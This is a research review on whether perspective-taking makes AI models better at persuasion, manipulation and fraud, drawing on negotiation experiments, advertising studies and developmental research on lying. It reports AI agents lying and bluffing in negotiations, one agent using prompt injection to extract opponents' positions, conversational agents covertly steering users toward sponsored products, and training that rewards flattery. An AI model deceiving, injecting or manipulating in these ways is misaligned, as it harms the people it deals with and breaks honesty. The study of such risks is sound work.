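# Perspective-taking as an offensive capability in AI persuasion and social engineering

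## What perspective-taking is, and the argument that it helps an attacker

Perspective-taking is working out what another person thinks, knows, wants and is likely to do. Teachers, nurses, negotiators and con artists all depend on it. Psychologists have studied it for decades, and since at least 2023 AI researchers have asked whether large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can do something similar with the people who talk to them. They have also asked whether a model that can do this is more persuasive and more useful for fraud.

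A woman is anxious about an electricity bill she cannot pay in full. An adviser who knows this can skip the tariff history, start with the payment plan and tell her, truthfully, that nobody will cut her off this month. A fraudster who understands her equally well can pose as the supplier and offer her relief in exchange for her card number. *Dissociating Empathy From Perspective-Taking* (Stietz, Jauk and colleagues, 2019), a review of the psychology, makes the general point that people take another person's perspective to help them or to manipulate them effectively.

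### Perspective-taking and its neighbours

Psychologists acknowledge that the vocabulary in this field is inconsistent. In *Defining key concepts for mental state attribution*, Quesque, Apperly and colleagues (2024) gathered 45 researchers to agree on terms, but no definition won unanimous support. For perspective-taking, 82.5% of the panel accepted the process "by which one represents others' mental states, by adopting their perspective". Research on bargaining uses a wider sense that includes prediction. In *Why It Pays to Get Inside the Head of Your Opponent*, Galinsky, Maddux and colleagues (2008) describe a capacity to see the world from someone else's viewpoint and so anticipate how that person will behave. The wider sense is more useful here because an attacker needs to predict how the target will behave.

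Empathy is feeling concern for another person or sharing their emotion, and it can occur separately from perspective-taking. A debt collector can work out which threat a debtor dreads and feel nothing for him, and a man can weep with a grieving friend while misreading what the friend thinks. The evidence that Stietz and colleagues review supports this distinction. Older adults are worse than younger ones at working out what others think but share feelings as readily as ever, and some four- and five-year-olds show empathy while failing tests of perspective-taking. In one study, people high in psychopathic traits did worse than others at reasoning about other minds automatically, but just as well when they reasoned deliberately.

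Theory of mind is the general ability to explain and predict behaviour by attributing beliefs, desires and intentions. Perspective-taking applies that ability to a particular person. A clerk who could easily see why a customer is upset but doesn't bother to has theory of mind but isn't taking the customer's perspective. Predicting behaviour doesn't always require theory of mind. In the classic test, Sally puts a marble in a basket, someone moves it to a box while she is away, and the person being tested has to say where she will look for it. Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind*, point out that the rule "people look for things where they last saw them" gives the right answer without referring to beliefs. They are more interested in a demanding form of the ability called planning theory of mind, which means using a causal model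 of someone's mind to choose actions that will change what that person believes or does.

Tailoring, which many papers call personalisation, is changing a message to fit a particular recipient. It doesn't require understanding the recipient, since a mailing program can put a first name into a form letter. A doctor may also notice that a patient is frightened but still read out the standard leaflet, which is understanding without tailoring. Access to data is separate from both. A bank may hold ten years of a customer's transactions that nobody has looked at, while a stranger at the counter may guess from one hesitant question that the same customer is afraid of going overdrawn.

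### What counts as manipulation

Persuasion is any communication meant to change what a person believes or does. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, a Google DeepMind study (Akbulut, Elasmar et al., 2026), treats manipulation as persuasion that works by bypassing a person's reasoning instead of engaging it. On this view, deception is a special case of manipulation in which someone deliberately causes a false belief.

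Philosophers doubt that these categories nest so neatly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) sorts accounts of manipulation into roughly three families, which treat it as bypassing reason, as trickery or as pressure, and gives counterexamples to all three. Most people would call a teenager's nagging for a new phone manipulative, for example, even though it deceives nobody. The entry also describes the view of the philosopher Shlomo Cohen, who gives up on a strict definition and instead lists features of typical cases. These include "getting into the target's head" and exploiting the target's psychological vulnerabilities. If Cohen is right, perspective-taking is part of what makes influence look manipulative. The DeepMind definition is still more practical for studying chatbots and fraud, though it misses some cases of plain pressure.

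Exploitation, in the sense that lets a researcher check for harm, means gaining at the target's expense, so that the target ends up worse off than without the exchange. Philosophers use the word more broadly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Exploitation* (2001) defines it as taking unfair advantage, which can leave both sides better off. In its example, which comes from John Locke, a merchant charges the captain of a ship in distress £5,000 for an anchor that would normally sell for £100. The merchant acts unjustly, although the captain would presumably rather have the anchor than not. The first, narrower sense excludes this case and hard bargaining in general.

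Social engineering is tricking people into giving up money, information or access. The *social engineering* entry in the glossary of NIST, the US standards institute, lists several official definitions. The simplest covers any attempt to trick someone into revealing information such as a password. In a fuller definition, the deceiver associates with the victim to gain their confidence and trust, and understanding the victim ought to matter most in this kind of attack. Spear phishing uses fraudulent messages written for a particular recipient, unlike bulk phishing. A pretext is the invented story that makes a fraudulent request look legitimate.

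Two cases are hard to classify under these definitions. The first is an argument whose claims are all true but selectively chosen. Breakey (2023), in *Is Rational Manipulation Permissible?*, imagines Anna and Bob discussing abortion. Anna, who is firmly pro-choice, withholds some facts about fetal development that Bob would count against her view, because she thinks they would mislead him. Everything she does tell him is true and relevant, and she sincerely believes her conclusion. Breakey holds that she still manipulates Bob unless he has a compelling reason to expect her to withhold such facts. On this account, a salesperson or politician who presents one side isn't manipulating, because everyone knows that they do this, and neither is someone who leaves facts out only because they ran out of time.

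As she sees it, Anna does not deceive Bob about abortion, though she may leave him with the false belief that he has heard the whole case. She also does not exploit him unless he ends up worse off. But she could not select her facts this way without perspective-taking, because she has to foresee which ones would sway him. An AI model with a picture of its user could select facts in the same way. Whether that is manipulative depends largely on what the user takes the model to be, since someone who thinks of a chatbot as a neutral adviser has no reason to expect it to argue for one side.

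The other hard case is the tailored message that benefits its reader. Suppose the supplier writes to the anxious woman in short, plain sentences and puts the payment plan first. The supplier has tailored the message to her state of mind, but she can still weigh every word, so this is persuasion. Now suppose the letter plays on her shame about debt, she rings the same afternoon, and the call saves her money. This letter bypassed her reasoning, though it benefited her. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, few philosophers hold that manipulation is wrong only when it harms, so most would still object to the second letter. The law can be more lenient. As Akbulut and colleagues describe it, Article 5 of the EU's AI Act prohibits subliminal techniques and the exploitation of vulnerabilities only where significant harm results or is likely, so it would probably allow the shaming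 letter.

Manipulation therefore concerns the means used and exploitation the results, so evidence of one is not evidence of the other. For the same reason, Akbulut and colleagues score a model's propensity (how often it uses manipulative techniques) separately from its efficacy (how far people's beliefs or behaviour change).

### The argument, premise by premise

Researchers warned early on that a model that understands people could be used against them, often at the end of a paper about something else. *Think Twice* (2023), which presents a prompting method that improves models' scores on theory-of-mind tests, closes with a note on deceptive automated persuasion for political or financial ends. *LLMs achieve adult human performance on higher-order theory of mind tasks* (2024) says that models with better-than-average theory of mind could give their users a powerful advantage over everyone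 else. In *A Survey of Theory of Mind in Large Language Models*, Nguyen (2025) argues that because people use theory of mind to deceive and exploit one another, better theory of mind in models could lead to more targeted fraud. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) makes the boldest claim, that a model that understands a user's values, biases and emotional vulnerabilities could craft "maximally persuasive content".

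These warnings run several claims together. Pulled apart, the argument goes like this:

1. Among people, understanding a target helps to exploit them.
2. AI models form accurate user models. (A user model is whatever a system holds about the person it is dealing with, whether someone supplied it, the system stored it or the model inferred it.)
3. Models can plan with these user models, choosing what to say for its effect on this particular person.
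4. Doing so makes their influence stronger than untailored influence.
5. The gain carries over to fraud.

Conclusion: user modelling raises the risk of harmful persuasion and social engineering.

Premise 1 would fail if people who take a target's perspective gained no more than people who don't. It would also fail if they gained only by finding deals that suit both sides, because they would then be profiting from understanding the target without exploiting them. This second possibility is plausible, since the perspective-takers' counterparts also did better in the negotiation experiments of Galinsky and colleagues.

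Premise 2 would be in serious doubt if models guessed no better about real users than someone who knows only the population averages. That looks unlikely for demographic facts, because Nguyen cites work in which models inferred age, gender and education from people's writing even after anonymisation. But an attacker cares less about someone's age than about what that person fears or believes today, and Nguyen presents such inference mainly as a future danger.

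Premise 3 would be false if models could recite facts about a person but not use them strategically, and there is already some evidence against it. In a game built by Moore and colleagues, persuaders had to win over a strictly rational computer program by choosing which facts to disclose. OpenAI's o3, an older reasoning model, excelled when it could see what the target knew and wanted, but did no better than chance when it had to find out. Yet when the targets were human, o3 was more persuasive than human persuaders. This second result is a problem for the whole argument. In late 2024, the review *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* could still suggest that poor mental modelling might limit AI persuasion. But if models persuade well without good mental modelling, AI persuasion may be dangerous for reasons that have little to do with understanding the target.

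This makes the argument depend mostly on premise 4. An experiment would refute that premise if the same model performed equally well on the same task with and without knowledge of the recipient. Comparing a chatbot with a leaflet or a human would not test it, because too much else changes at once. Akbulut and colleagues describe the findings on personalisation so far as conflicting.

Premise 5 needs its own test because a scammer needs the target to click or pay, perhaps within minutes, whereas a voter reading about tax policy weighs an argument. The scam message also has to get past a spam filter first. If messages written for one recipient deceived no more people than competent generic ones, the premise would be false, however well tailoring worked in politics.

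Premise 1 supports the others by analogy and would be unnecessary if there were direct evidence for premises 4 and 5. The conclusion could be true even if premise 4 is false. An attacker could use a model's profiles of many people to pick out the most vulnerable and send them all the same message. Or tailoring messages could become much easier without becoming more effective.

### Three routes to harm

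Street (2024), in *LLM Theory of Mind and Alignment*, notes that a model's deception could emerge by accident from a tendency within the model, or it could serve a developer's economic incentives or a bad actor's goals. The distinction matters because the target, the culprit and the source of the information differ in each case.

When a criminal uses a model, the user is the attacker, and the target is someone else who may never knowingly talk to an AI. The model's information about the target comes from the attacker or from public sources. *Assessing Spear-Phishing Website Generation in Large Language Model Coding Agents* (2026) places this use in a long history of automated social engineering, most of it mass mailing in the hope of reaching someone vulnerable. It also notes that defenders can use the same models to detect phishing, so a theoretical gain for the attacker may not hold in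 practice.

A company steering its own users has a far richer source of information about them in their conversations. Advertising in AI assistants has already begun. *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026) found from platforms' own documentation that sponsored units are so far clearly labelled, and that OpenAI tests advertisements on eligible Free and Go users of ChatGPT but not on paid tiers. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026), 2,012 participants chose an e-book through either a search engine or a conversational agent, without knowing that the experimenters had marked a random fifth of the catalogue as sponsored. With ordinary search placement, 22.4% picked a sponsored book. With an agent trying to persuade them, 61.2% did, and most never noticed the steering. "Sponsored" labels made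 no significant difference, which counts against the idea that people protect themselves once they know they are hearing one side. Because the study compared a persuasive agent with a search page, it cannot show how much of the gap, if any, came from knowing the individual reader.

*AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* (2026) traces the problem to the developer's conflict of interest. A developer has this conflict if it profits from users' continued engagement and also controls the responses that shape their judgment. On the fiduciary view, the conflict is a breach of loyalty even if no user loses by it, which makes the charge much wider than exploitation.

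The training route can lead to manipulation without anyone intending it. Developers commonly train models on human ratings, which reward answers that people like. Street's example is a voter who wants the best candidate for the community but prefers answers that don't challenge a comfortable bias. A model that predicts reactions well will be good at supplying such answers. The effect could grow over long use, and *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* warns that a system may shift users' preferences towards whatever it can satisfy more easily. In practice this route overlaps with the previous one, because a company that trains for engagement has chosen the training signal even if it never wanted the manipulation.

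The routes also depend on the premises to different degrees. A criminal can research the victim and give the model the results, so the model's own ability to infer matters less. A company can harm its users a lot without premise 5, because selling people things they would otherwise have turned down is usually not fraud. The training route requires the least planning from the model, because if flattering a certain kind of user earns higher ratings, the model can learn to flatter in response to the right cues without any causal understanding of that user's mind.

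## Negotiation: who gains when one side understands the other

Negotiation is a convenient way to test whether understanding people helps to exploit them. An experimenter can give each side a private list of what every outcome is worth, let them negotiate, and add up the points each side earned. The experimenter can then distinguish creating value (finding a deal that is worth more in total) from claiming value (getting a larger part of that total). Creating value can benefit both sides, while claiming it comes at the other side's expense. Even a lopsided deal, however, is exploitation in the strict sense only if the loser would have done better to walk away.

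### The gas station and the job offer

Galinsky and colleagues ran three studies with MBA students, and in two of them pairs bargained over the sale of a gas station. The most the buyer could pay was less than the least the seller could accept, so they couldn't agree on price alone. But the seller wanted the money for a sailing trip and would need a job afterwards, and the buyer needed managers to run the station. A pair that discovered this could agree on a lower price and a future job for the seller.

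In the first study nobody received special instructions, and 24 of 35 pairs found such a deal. A week later the students filled in a questionnaire about how readily they take other people's perspectives. Pairs with higher scores had done better, though the result only just reached statistical significance. When the researchers analyzed each role separately, only the buyer's score predicted success. They suggest this is because the seller has to mention the trip, but mentioning it helps only if the buyer draws the information out and sees its value.

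In the second study, which had 76 pairs, the researchers told some buyers to work out what the seller was thinking and what interests lay behind the sale, some to imagine what the seller was feeling, and the rest to concentrate on their own role. Pairs with a perspective-taking buyer reached a deal 76% of the time, compared with 54% for pairs with an empathic buyer and 39% for the control group. The difference between perspective-taking and the control group is fairly reliable, but the difference between perspective-taking and empathy could be due to chance (p = 0.089). Sellers rated their treatment by empathic buyers highest, at 6.3 out of 7, compared with 5.7 for perspective-takers and 5.0 for controls.

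Neither study can show which side gained more, because the researchers recorded only whether a pair reached a deal, not what the deal was worth to each side. The third study recorded that value. In 73 pairs, a recruiter and a job candidate negotiated eight issues for points, and only the recruiter received the special instructions.

| What the recruiter was to do | Recruiter's points | Candidate's points | Total | Recruiter's share |
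|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consider own role (control) | 5,515 | 5,446 | 10,961 | 50.3% |
| Imagine the candidate's feelings | 5,092 | 6,619 | 11,711 | 43.5% |
| Understand the candidate's thinking | 6,220 | 5,930 | 12,150 | 51.2% |

Perspective-taking recruiters scored 705 points more than control recruiters, and the candidates facing them scored 484 points more than control candidates. The recruiters' share of the total barely changed, so they did better mainly because the total was larger. Their pairs found the best possible deal, worth 13,200 points, 40% of the time, compared with 12% for control pairs.

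Even the recruiters' raw gain of 705 points could easily be luck, because there were fewer than 50 pairs and individual scores varied widely, with standard deviations above 2,000 points. Galinsky and colleagues found a significant effect after adjusting for the candidate's score, but when that score is held fixed, a recruiter can only score more by making the total larger. The study is therefore good evidence that perspective-taking creates value, but weak evidence that it helps anyone claim it. The recruiters did not exploit the candidates, who did better than they would have against an ordinary recruiter.

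The empathic recruiters did worst. Their scores were not significantly below those of the controls, but their candidates took most of the extra value. Galinsky and colleagues extrapolate that a negotiator would get the best individual result by taking the perspective of an opponent who already feels empathy for them, which is roughly what a confidence trickster hopes for. They did not test this combination.

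### Using the same knowledge to trade or to extract

Two of the eight issues show how the extra value arises and how a less generous recruiter could have kept more of it. Getting their way on the bonus is worth 4,000 points to the candidate but only 1,600 to the recruiter. For vacation time, the figures are reversed. Suppose each side's points on an issue fall evenly to zero as that side gives way.

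| Deal | Candidate | Recruiter | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Split both issues down the middle | 2,800 | 2,800 | 5,600 |
| Candidate wins on bonus, recruiter on vacation | 4,000 | 4,000 | 8,000 |
| Candidate gets 75% of the way on bonus, recruiter wins on vacation | 3,000 | 4,400 | 7,400 |
| Candidate gets 60% of the way on bonus, recruiter wins on vacation | 2,400 | 4,640 | 7,040 |

Splitting both issues gives each side half of 4,000 plus half of 1,600. This looks fair, and two people who each assume the other shares their priorities will probably stop there. Such waste seems common. In *Choose Your Agent* (2026), which tests AI advisers in a chip-trading game, groups of people without AI captured only 53.7% of the available gain. The paper attributes this to cautious trades and a preference for even, one-for-one swaps.

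A recruiter who knows the candidate's priorities can propose the full trade. But if she doesn't know his, he can instead hide how little the bonus matters to him, present it as a painful concession, and offer her three-quarters of what she wants in return for his vacation terms. She ends up with 3,000 points. She may be pleased, because that beats the compromise, but she could have had 1,000 more. The recruiter gains only 400 of those points, and neither side gets the other 600.

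He could also invent a finance department that refuses to go above 60%. This leaves her with 2,400, less than the simple compromise would have given her. Whether he has exploited her depends on what else she could have done. If her only alternative was unemployment, worth nothing on this scale, she is still better off with the job. If she turned down a rival offer worth 2,600 because she believed his story, she is worse off than if she had never negotiated with him.

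The recruiter understands the candidate equally well in all of these cases. The outcome depends on whether he is honest and whether she understands him. If she knew how little the bonus cost him, he would gain little by pretending to be reluctant or citing the finance department.

There is less direct evidence that people use perspective-taking to claim value. Galinsky and colleagues cite Neale and Bazerman (1983), who found that people with a stronger tendency to take others' perspectives won more concessions from their opponents. This supports the suspicion that perspective-taking helps negotiators gain at the other side's expense, though people with that tendency may differ from others in many ways. Galinsky and Mussweiler (2001) studied first offers, which tend to pull the final price towards them. They found that a negotiator who receives a first offer can use perspective-taking defensively,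 countering this pull by thinking about the opponent's alternatives.

### Imagining a view and asking for it

All of this assumes that a negotiator who tries to see the other side's view sees it correctly. Eyal, Steffel and Epley (2018), in *Perspective Mistaking*, tested that assumption in 25 experiments. They asked people to read emotions from faces, spot fake smiles, detect lies and predict the tastes of partners and strangers, and told some of them to take the other person's perspective. About two-thirds of people in a separate survey expected this instruction to help. The instruction did not consistently improve accuracy and, if anything, made people slightly less accurate.

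The last experiment compared imagining with asking. In 104 couples, one partner predicted how the other would respond to 20 opinion statements on a seven-point scale. People who used whatever method they liked predicted an average of 4.9 responses exactly. Those who first spent five minutes writing about a day in their partner's life, as if they were the partner, got 4.0 right. Those who spent the five minutes asking their partner about the statements got 8.6 right. Asking about half of the statements helped only with that half. On average, participants thought they had about 14 right when they had about 6.

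Eyal and colleagues ask where the gains in negotiation come from. Telling people to take the other side's perspective might give them real insight, but it might also make them more willing to cooperate or remind them to use what they already know. The choice of setting matters too, because researchers tend to study buyers and sellers, or others whose views are known to differ. People there will become more accurate if they just stop assuming that the other side thinks as they do, even if they learn nothing about the individual they are dealing with.

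Later negotiation studies do not settle the question. Eyal and colleagues cite Trötschel and colleagues (2011) and Gilin and colleagues (2013), along with the gas-station paper, as evidence that perspective-taking can improve results for both sides where pure self-interest does harm. The 2013 paper shares three authors with the gas-station paper, so it isn't fully independent support. In its test of accuracy, perspective-takers were better than empathisers at picking out generous partners for a money-sharing game, but the partners were hypothetical and the researchers used their own judgement as the right answer. In competitive negotiations, however, Epley, Caruso and Bazerman (2006) found that people who took their opponents' perspective overestimated how selfish those opponents would be.

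Being told to think about the seller may make a buyer ask more questions, which would reconcile these findings. That explanation would fit the first gas-station study, where success depended on the person whose job was to draw out information. It is a guess, because Galinsky and colleagues measured deals and points but not what the buyers had learned.

An attacker who only imagines what a target thinks will often be wrong without knowing it. Getting the target to talk will teach the attacker a good deal, and asking questions may also lower the target's guard. *Perspectives in Negotiation*, a report from the Association for Psychological Science's 2008 convention, describes students arguing online with an opponent who held an unpopular view. The students rated the opponent as warmer and more open-minded when the opponent asked them a single clarifying question.

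### Agents that reason about each other

A programmer can set how far each software agent reasons about the other, whereas nobody can be sure what people think after reading an instruction. In *Negotiating with other minds*, de Weerd, Verbrugge and Verheij (2015) built agents that trade coloured chips. Each player needs certain colours to cross a board towards a goal that the other cannot see. Leftover chips are also worth a few points, so the players can help each other but also compete.

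A zero-order agent has no theory of mind and learns which kinds of offer the other side tends to accept. A first-order agent also reasons about the other side's goal. A second-order agent also considers what the other side will conclude from the agent's offers.

Two zero-order agents can trade well, but each does better by being stubborn, and the talks fail if neither ever concedes. A first-order agent prevents this failure by conceding, because a small gain is better than none, but its zero-order opponent then gets the larger share. In this setting, a modest ability to model the other side makes an agent easier to pressure into concessions.

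Second-order agents do much better, usually taking the larger share from first-order agents even when their picture of the opponent is inaccurate. One of their tactics is to open with an offer they expect the other side to refuse, because the refusal will come with a counter-offer that suits them. This is close to planning theory of mind, since the agent chooses its offer to influence the other's beliefs. However, two second-order agents divide the gains about evenly, and second-order reasoning adds nothing against a zero-order agent. de Weerd, Verbrugge and Verheij (2022), in *Higher-order theory of mind is especially useful in unpredictable negotiations*, found that theory of mind brings little benefit in predictable settings and more where conditions keep changing.

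In the 2015 paper, 27 students also negotiated with the agents. The students scored 60 points more than the zero-order agents, 50 fewer than the first-order agents and about the same as the second-order ones. When they faced a second-order agent, they began to use more second-order reasoning themselves, although nobody had told them that their opponents differed. De Weerd and colleagues report that neither side systematically exploited the other. The rules made exploitation unlikely, because the agents never accepted an offer that would lower their score and the students could always withdraw.

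### Warmth, toughness or understanding

Language models bargain in ordinary prose, so their manner could matter more than how well they understand the other side. In the largest trial, *Advancing AI Negotiations*, Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues (2025) invited 253 people to write instructions for negotiating agents that all ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small and now old OpenAI model. The agents held about 120,000 negotiations over a chair, a tenancy and a job. Another model scored each set of instructions for warmth and dominance.

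Warm agents closed more deals, and in negotiations over several issues this earned them more points overall. Among completed deals, however, warm agents earned less, while dominant agents earned more but the two sides' combined total was smaller. One simple reading is that warmth gets people to agree and dominance gets better terms, which would not require theory of mind.

The measures don't cleanly separate warmth and dominance from perspective-taking. Vaccaro and colleagues define warmth to include understanding other people's needs and interests, so it includes some perspective-taking. Dominant agents asked more direct questions, which may have helped them gather information. The entrants also chose their own instructions, and those who asked for a warm agent may have written instructions that were better or worse in other ways.

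Two individual entries are more informative about understanding the other side. The agent that claimed the most value used prompt injection, a technical attack in which text from one party overrides another model's instructions, to make opponents reveal their bargaining positions. It then pressured them whenever they offered less. It obtained their perspective without having to imagine it or use any social insight. The other agents rated it among the worst 4% to deal with. The overall winner prepared thoroughly before negotiating, and considered the other side's likely priorities. It reached a deal 81% of the time and ranked in the 99th percentile for creating value, the 93rd for claiming it and the 97th for its counterparts' satisfaction. But it also worked through its own goals, prices and strategy, so its results don't show how much thinking about the other side contributed.

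Zhu, Cui and colleagues (2026) come closer to a direct test in *PieArena*. They gave 13 language models an optional support system with one part that tracks the other side's perspective and preferences and another that plans each round. In one exercise, two copies of the same model negotiated a job offer. The support raised the value created from 80% to 90% of the maximum for Claude Opus 4.5, from 75% to 86% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, and only from 96% to 97% for GPT-5. Pairs of trained MBA students created 87%. When different models competed, the support again helped weak models most. The researchers switched both parts on together in these comparisons, so the gains could come from planning as much as from perspective-taking.

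The same researchers set GPT-5 against MBA students who had just taken a negotiation course. When the two sides haggled over a property price, the model took 60.3% of the gain, and the support system made no significant difference to its share. In a job negotiation with several issues, the students took 53.8%, which is statistically indistinguishable from an even split. These results fit poorly with the idea that GPT-5 wins by reading people. A negotiation with several issues should reward insight into the other side's priorities, yet the model had a clear advantage only when haggling over price. The comparison is not quite fair, since the students had been coached on multi-issue negotiation immediately beforehand.

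Bluffing may account for part of the results. In the contests between models, those that lied more than their opponents tended to get more. A one-standard-deviation increase in the difference in lying was associated with about 1.9 percentage points more of the gain. Lying was often more frequent in price haggling, where Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate rose from 23% to 50%. Zhu and colleagues suggest that a single price leaves more room for uncheckable claims about costs or rival quotes. A bluff works better if the liar knows what the other side will believe, but a liar can also bluff without knowing this, and the correlation doesn't show which happened. Lying also isn't essential, since Grok-4 lied in about 11% of cases and still competed well.

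Toughness on its own doesn't explain much either. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), Claude agents bought and sold real belongings for 69 of the company's employees. When employees asked for hard bargaining, their agents sold goods for about $6 more, but nearly all of this came from higher asking prices, and the instruction itself had no significant effect. *Personality Engineering with AI Agents* (Vaccaro and Curhan, 2026) describes a similarly mixed picture among people. It cites a study by Sinaceur and Tiedens, which found that anger won concessions only from counterparts who had poor alternatives. If that is right, a tough negotiator needs to know how badly the other side needs the deal. It is less clear how far such findings apply to AI negotiators, since Vaccaro and Curhan also report conflicting evidence on whether people respond to them as they would to a person.

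General ability may also explain who gains. In Anthropic's market, the stronger Claude Opus 4.5 got better prices than the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. But *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026), a study of 9,840 supply-chain negotiations between nine models, found that a model's provider was a more reliable predictor of who gained than its capability rank. This suggests that how a model is trained matters as well as its intelligence. Neither experiment isolates how well a model understood its opponent.

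### Who lost

Some negotiators accepted deals that left them worse off than walking away. Zhu and colleagues checked whether each agent's deals were at least as good as no deal. Most models passed every time or nearly so, but ERNIE-4.5 passed in only 95.0% of cases and Gemini 2.5 Flash in 97.5%. The researchers think such models may be too eager to agree. An opponent could exploit this eagerness without understanding anything else about them.

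More often the losing side still gained from the deal but got a smaller share, as the MBA students who haggled with GPT-5 did. In the consumer negotiations of *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025), buyers with weaker agents paid roughly 2% more than buyers whose agents matched the seller's. Sometimes both sides lost. Liang and Xu's agents took 2.98 rounds on average to agree, compared with 1.25 for an ideal pair, and the delay destroyed 21% to 34% of the possible gain.

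People with a weaker agent may not notice that they are getting worse deals. In Anthropic's market, a stronger agent sold the same item for $2.68 more on average and bought it for $2.45 less, when the median price was $12. One broken folding bike sold to the same buyer for $65 when Opus was the seller's agent and $38 when Haiku was. Yet participants rated the deals about equally fair whichever model had represented them, at 4.05 and 4.06 on a scale where 4 is the midpoint. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 11 preferred their results with Haiku.

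## Deception and fraud among people

Most of the losers in these negotiations still got something, whereas a fraud victim can lose a password or a year's savings and get nothing back. Perspective-taking could contribute to fraud by making people more willing to deceive or by making them better at it, and evidence for one isn't evidence for the other. A man who becomes convinced that every other bidder at a car auction is lying may start lying too, even if he is bad at it. A doctor who understands her patients very well may never deceive them, though she probably could.

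### Willingness to cheat

Thinking about other people's interests can lead someone to take more, even while judging that a smaller share would be fair. Epley, Caruso and Bazerman (2006) found this in a series of experiments on dividing scarce resources, reported in *When perspective taking increases taking*. *The Darker Side of Perspective Taking*, a summary from the Program on Negotiation at Harvard Law School, describes one experiment in which participants divided high-quality chocolate chips for a baking contest. Half considered only how much it would be fair to take for themselves. The others considered what would be fair for everyone and wrote down a share for each party. The second group named a smaller fair share for themselves but took more chips than the first.

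Epley and colleagues explain this by what people expect of each other: those who consider a competition from the others' perspective expect them to take what they can, so they try to take it first. The effect was weaker in cooperative settings. In a related chapter, *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly of Perspective Taking in Groups* (2006), the same researchers write of "cynical theories about how others will behave", which can have this effect even if they are false. Mason, Wiley and Ames (2018) found that negotiators assume a sizable share of other people embrace deceptive tactics, and overestimate how many share their own views on deception. The more pessimistic negotiators were about other people's ethics, the more dishonest they were themselves, even after controlling for their own stated principles.

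In *From Glue to Gasoline*, Pierce, Kilduff and colleagues (2013) tested whether the effect depends on who the other person is. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Dark Side of Empathy* describes one experiment in which 70 MBA students recalled someone they had either competed or cooperated with, then imagined negotiating with that person. Some considered their own approach, while others imagined the other person's tactics. Imagining a competitor's tactics made students more willing to use unethical tactics themselves, but imagining a cooperator's tactics made no difference.

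This evidence is modest because the 70 students were split into four groups, with fewer than 20 in each, and reported only what they would be willing to do. The instruction also specifically mentioned tactics, which is likely to make people with a rival in mind think of dirty ones.

The other experiment measured actual cheating. After the same exercise, 233 MBA students had four minutes to solve four anagrams, two of which had no solution, and then reported how many they had solved. Anyone who reported more than two was lying. Among the students who had taken the other person's perspective, those who had recalled a competitor were more likely to exaggerate than those who had recalled a cooperator. Understanding a rival doesn't help anyone lie about anagrams, so this result concerns only the willingness to lie. Pierce and colleagues prefer the explanation that people cheat to avoid being exploited,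 but that doesn't fit this result well, because lying about the anagrams protected nobody from the rival. Perhaps thinking about a rival puts people in a competitive mood that carries over into the next task.

Empathy seems to discourage deception more than perspective-taking does. Two correlational studies in *Moral Emotions and Unethical Bargaining* (Cohen, 2010) compared people's personalities with their views of underhand negotiating tactics. More empathic people disapproved more of misrepresentation, improper information-gathering, attacks on an opponent's network and faked emotion, but people who readily took others' perspectives did not. Disapproval of false promises was linked more to a tendency to feel guilt than to empathy. However, people may use tactics they disapprove of, and an average across situations could hide any opposite effects of competition and cooperation.

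Taking a deceiver's perspective can also make people less tolerant of deception. Consumers who are highly conscious of their own morality sometimes judge a dishonest marketer more harshly after putting themselves in the marketer's place, apparently because they want to distance themselves from someone immoral. Other research has found that the same exercise makes consumers more forgiving. Both findings are about how people judge someone else's dishonesty, which is weak evidence of what they would do themselves.

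There is little evidence that people with manipulative personalities have unusual insight into others. The people high in psychopathic traits whom Stietz and colleagues describe were at best as good as anyone else at reasoning about other minds. If that holds generally, such people differ from others mainly in what they are willing to do with an ordinary level of understanding.

### Skill at deceiving

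A liar has to make someone else believe something false, so it helps to know that other people can have false beliefs. *Theory-of-Mind Training Causes Honest Young Children to Lie* (Ding, Wellman and colleagues, 2015) tested whether teaching children this makes them lie. A child hid a candy under one of two cups, and an adult asked where it was and looked wherever the child pointed. The child could keep the candy only by lying, and ten candies won a favourite sticker. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Understanding Others' Thoughts Enables Young Kids to Lie*, the researchers selected 42 children, aged about three, who had told the truth all ten times.

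They randomly assigned these children to six sessions of theory-of-mind training or of unrelated reasoning tasks. In a typical training exercise, a child discovered that a pencil box held something other than pencils and then had to say what another person would expect to find in it. The trained children became better at such questions and also lied more in the candy game than the control group. The difference lasted more than a month.

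All of the children had wanted the sticker from the start, so the natural explanation is that the training gave them an ability they had lacked. But they may also have learned that tricks are allowed, since a pencil box with no pencils in it is itself a small trick. The control children also lied more as the tests went on, though still less than the trained children, so practice alone must teach some of the lying. A child can discover that pointing to the wrong cup wins candy without thinking about anyone's beliefs.

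Gao, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Advanced theory of mind and children's prosocial lie-telling in middle childhood*, found a similar effect with kind lies. They tested whether 66 children aged nine and ten would say they liked a disappointing present, such as a crumpled piece of paper, when the giver asked. None had lied to spare the giver's feelings in an earlier test. Half the children then took four weekly lessons on what story characters think and want. Two weeks after the lessons, the trained children averaged 0.81 out of 2 on a scale of polite lying, compared with 0.21 for the control group. Six months later the difference had disappeared.

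The lessons may have taught lying more directly than the researchers intended. They left out a story about a white lie to avoid this, but in one remaining story a girl gets her friend off a swing by inventing a message from his mother, and in another a rich beggar claims he can't afford food. The children also discussed what a character could do or say to change someone else's mind. This exercise is close to planning theory of mind, which may matter more for deception than recognising a false belief.

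Studies that follow children without training them find weaker links. Zhao, Shang and colleagues (2021), in *A Longitudinal Study of the Relations Between Theory of Mind, Executive Function, and Lying*, tested 97 children three times, about four months apart, starting when they were nearly four. Understanding false beliefs did not predict later lying, but self-control did, as did the simpler understanding that other people want different things and may not know what the child knows. Gao and colleagues cite two meta-analyses that found only a small association between theory of mind and lying. In one, the association was about as strong for kind lies as for antisocial ones.

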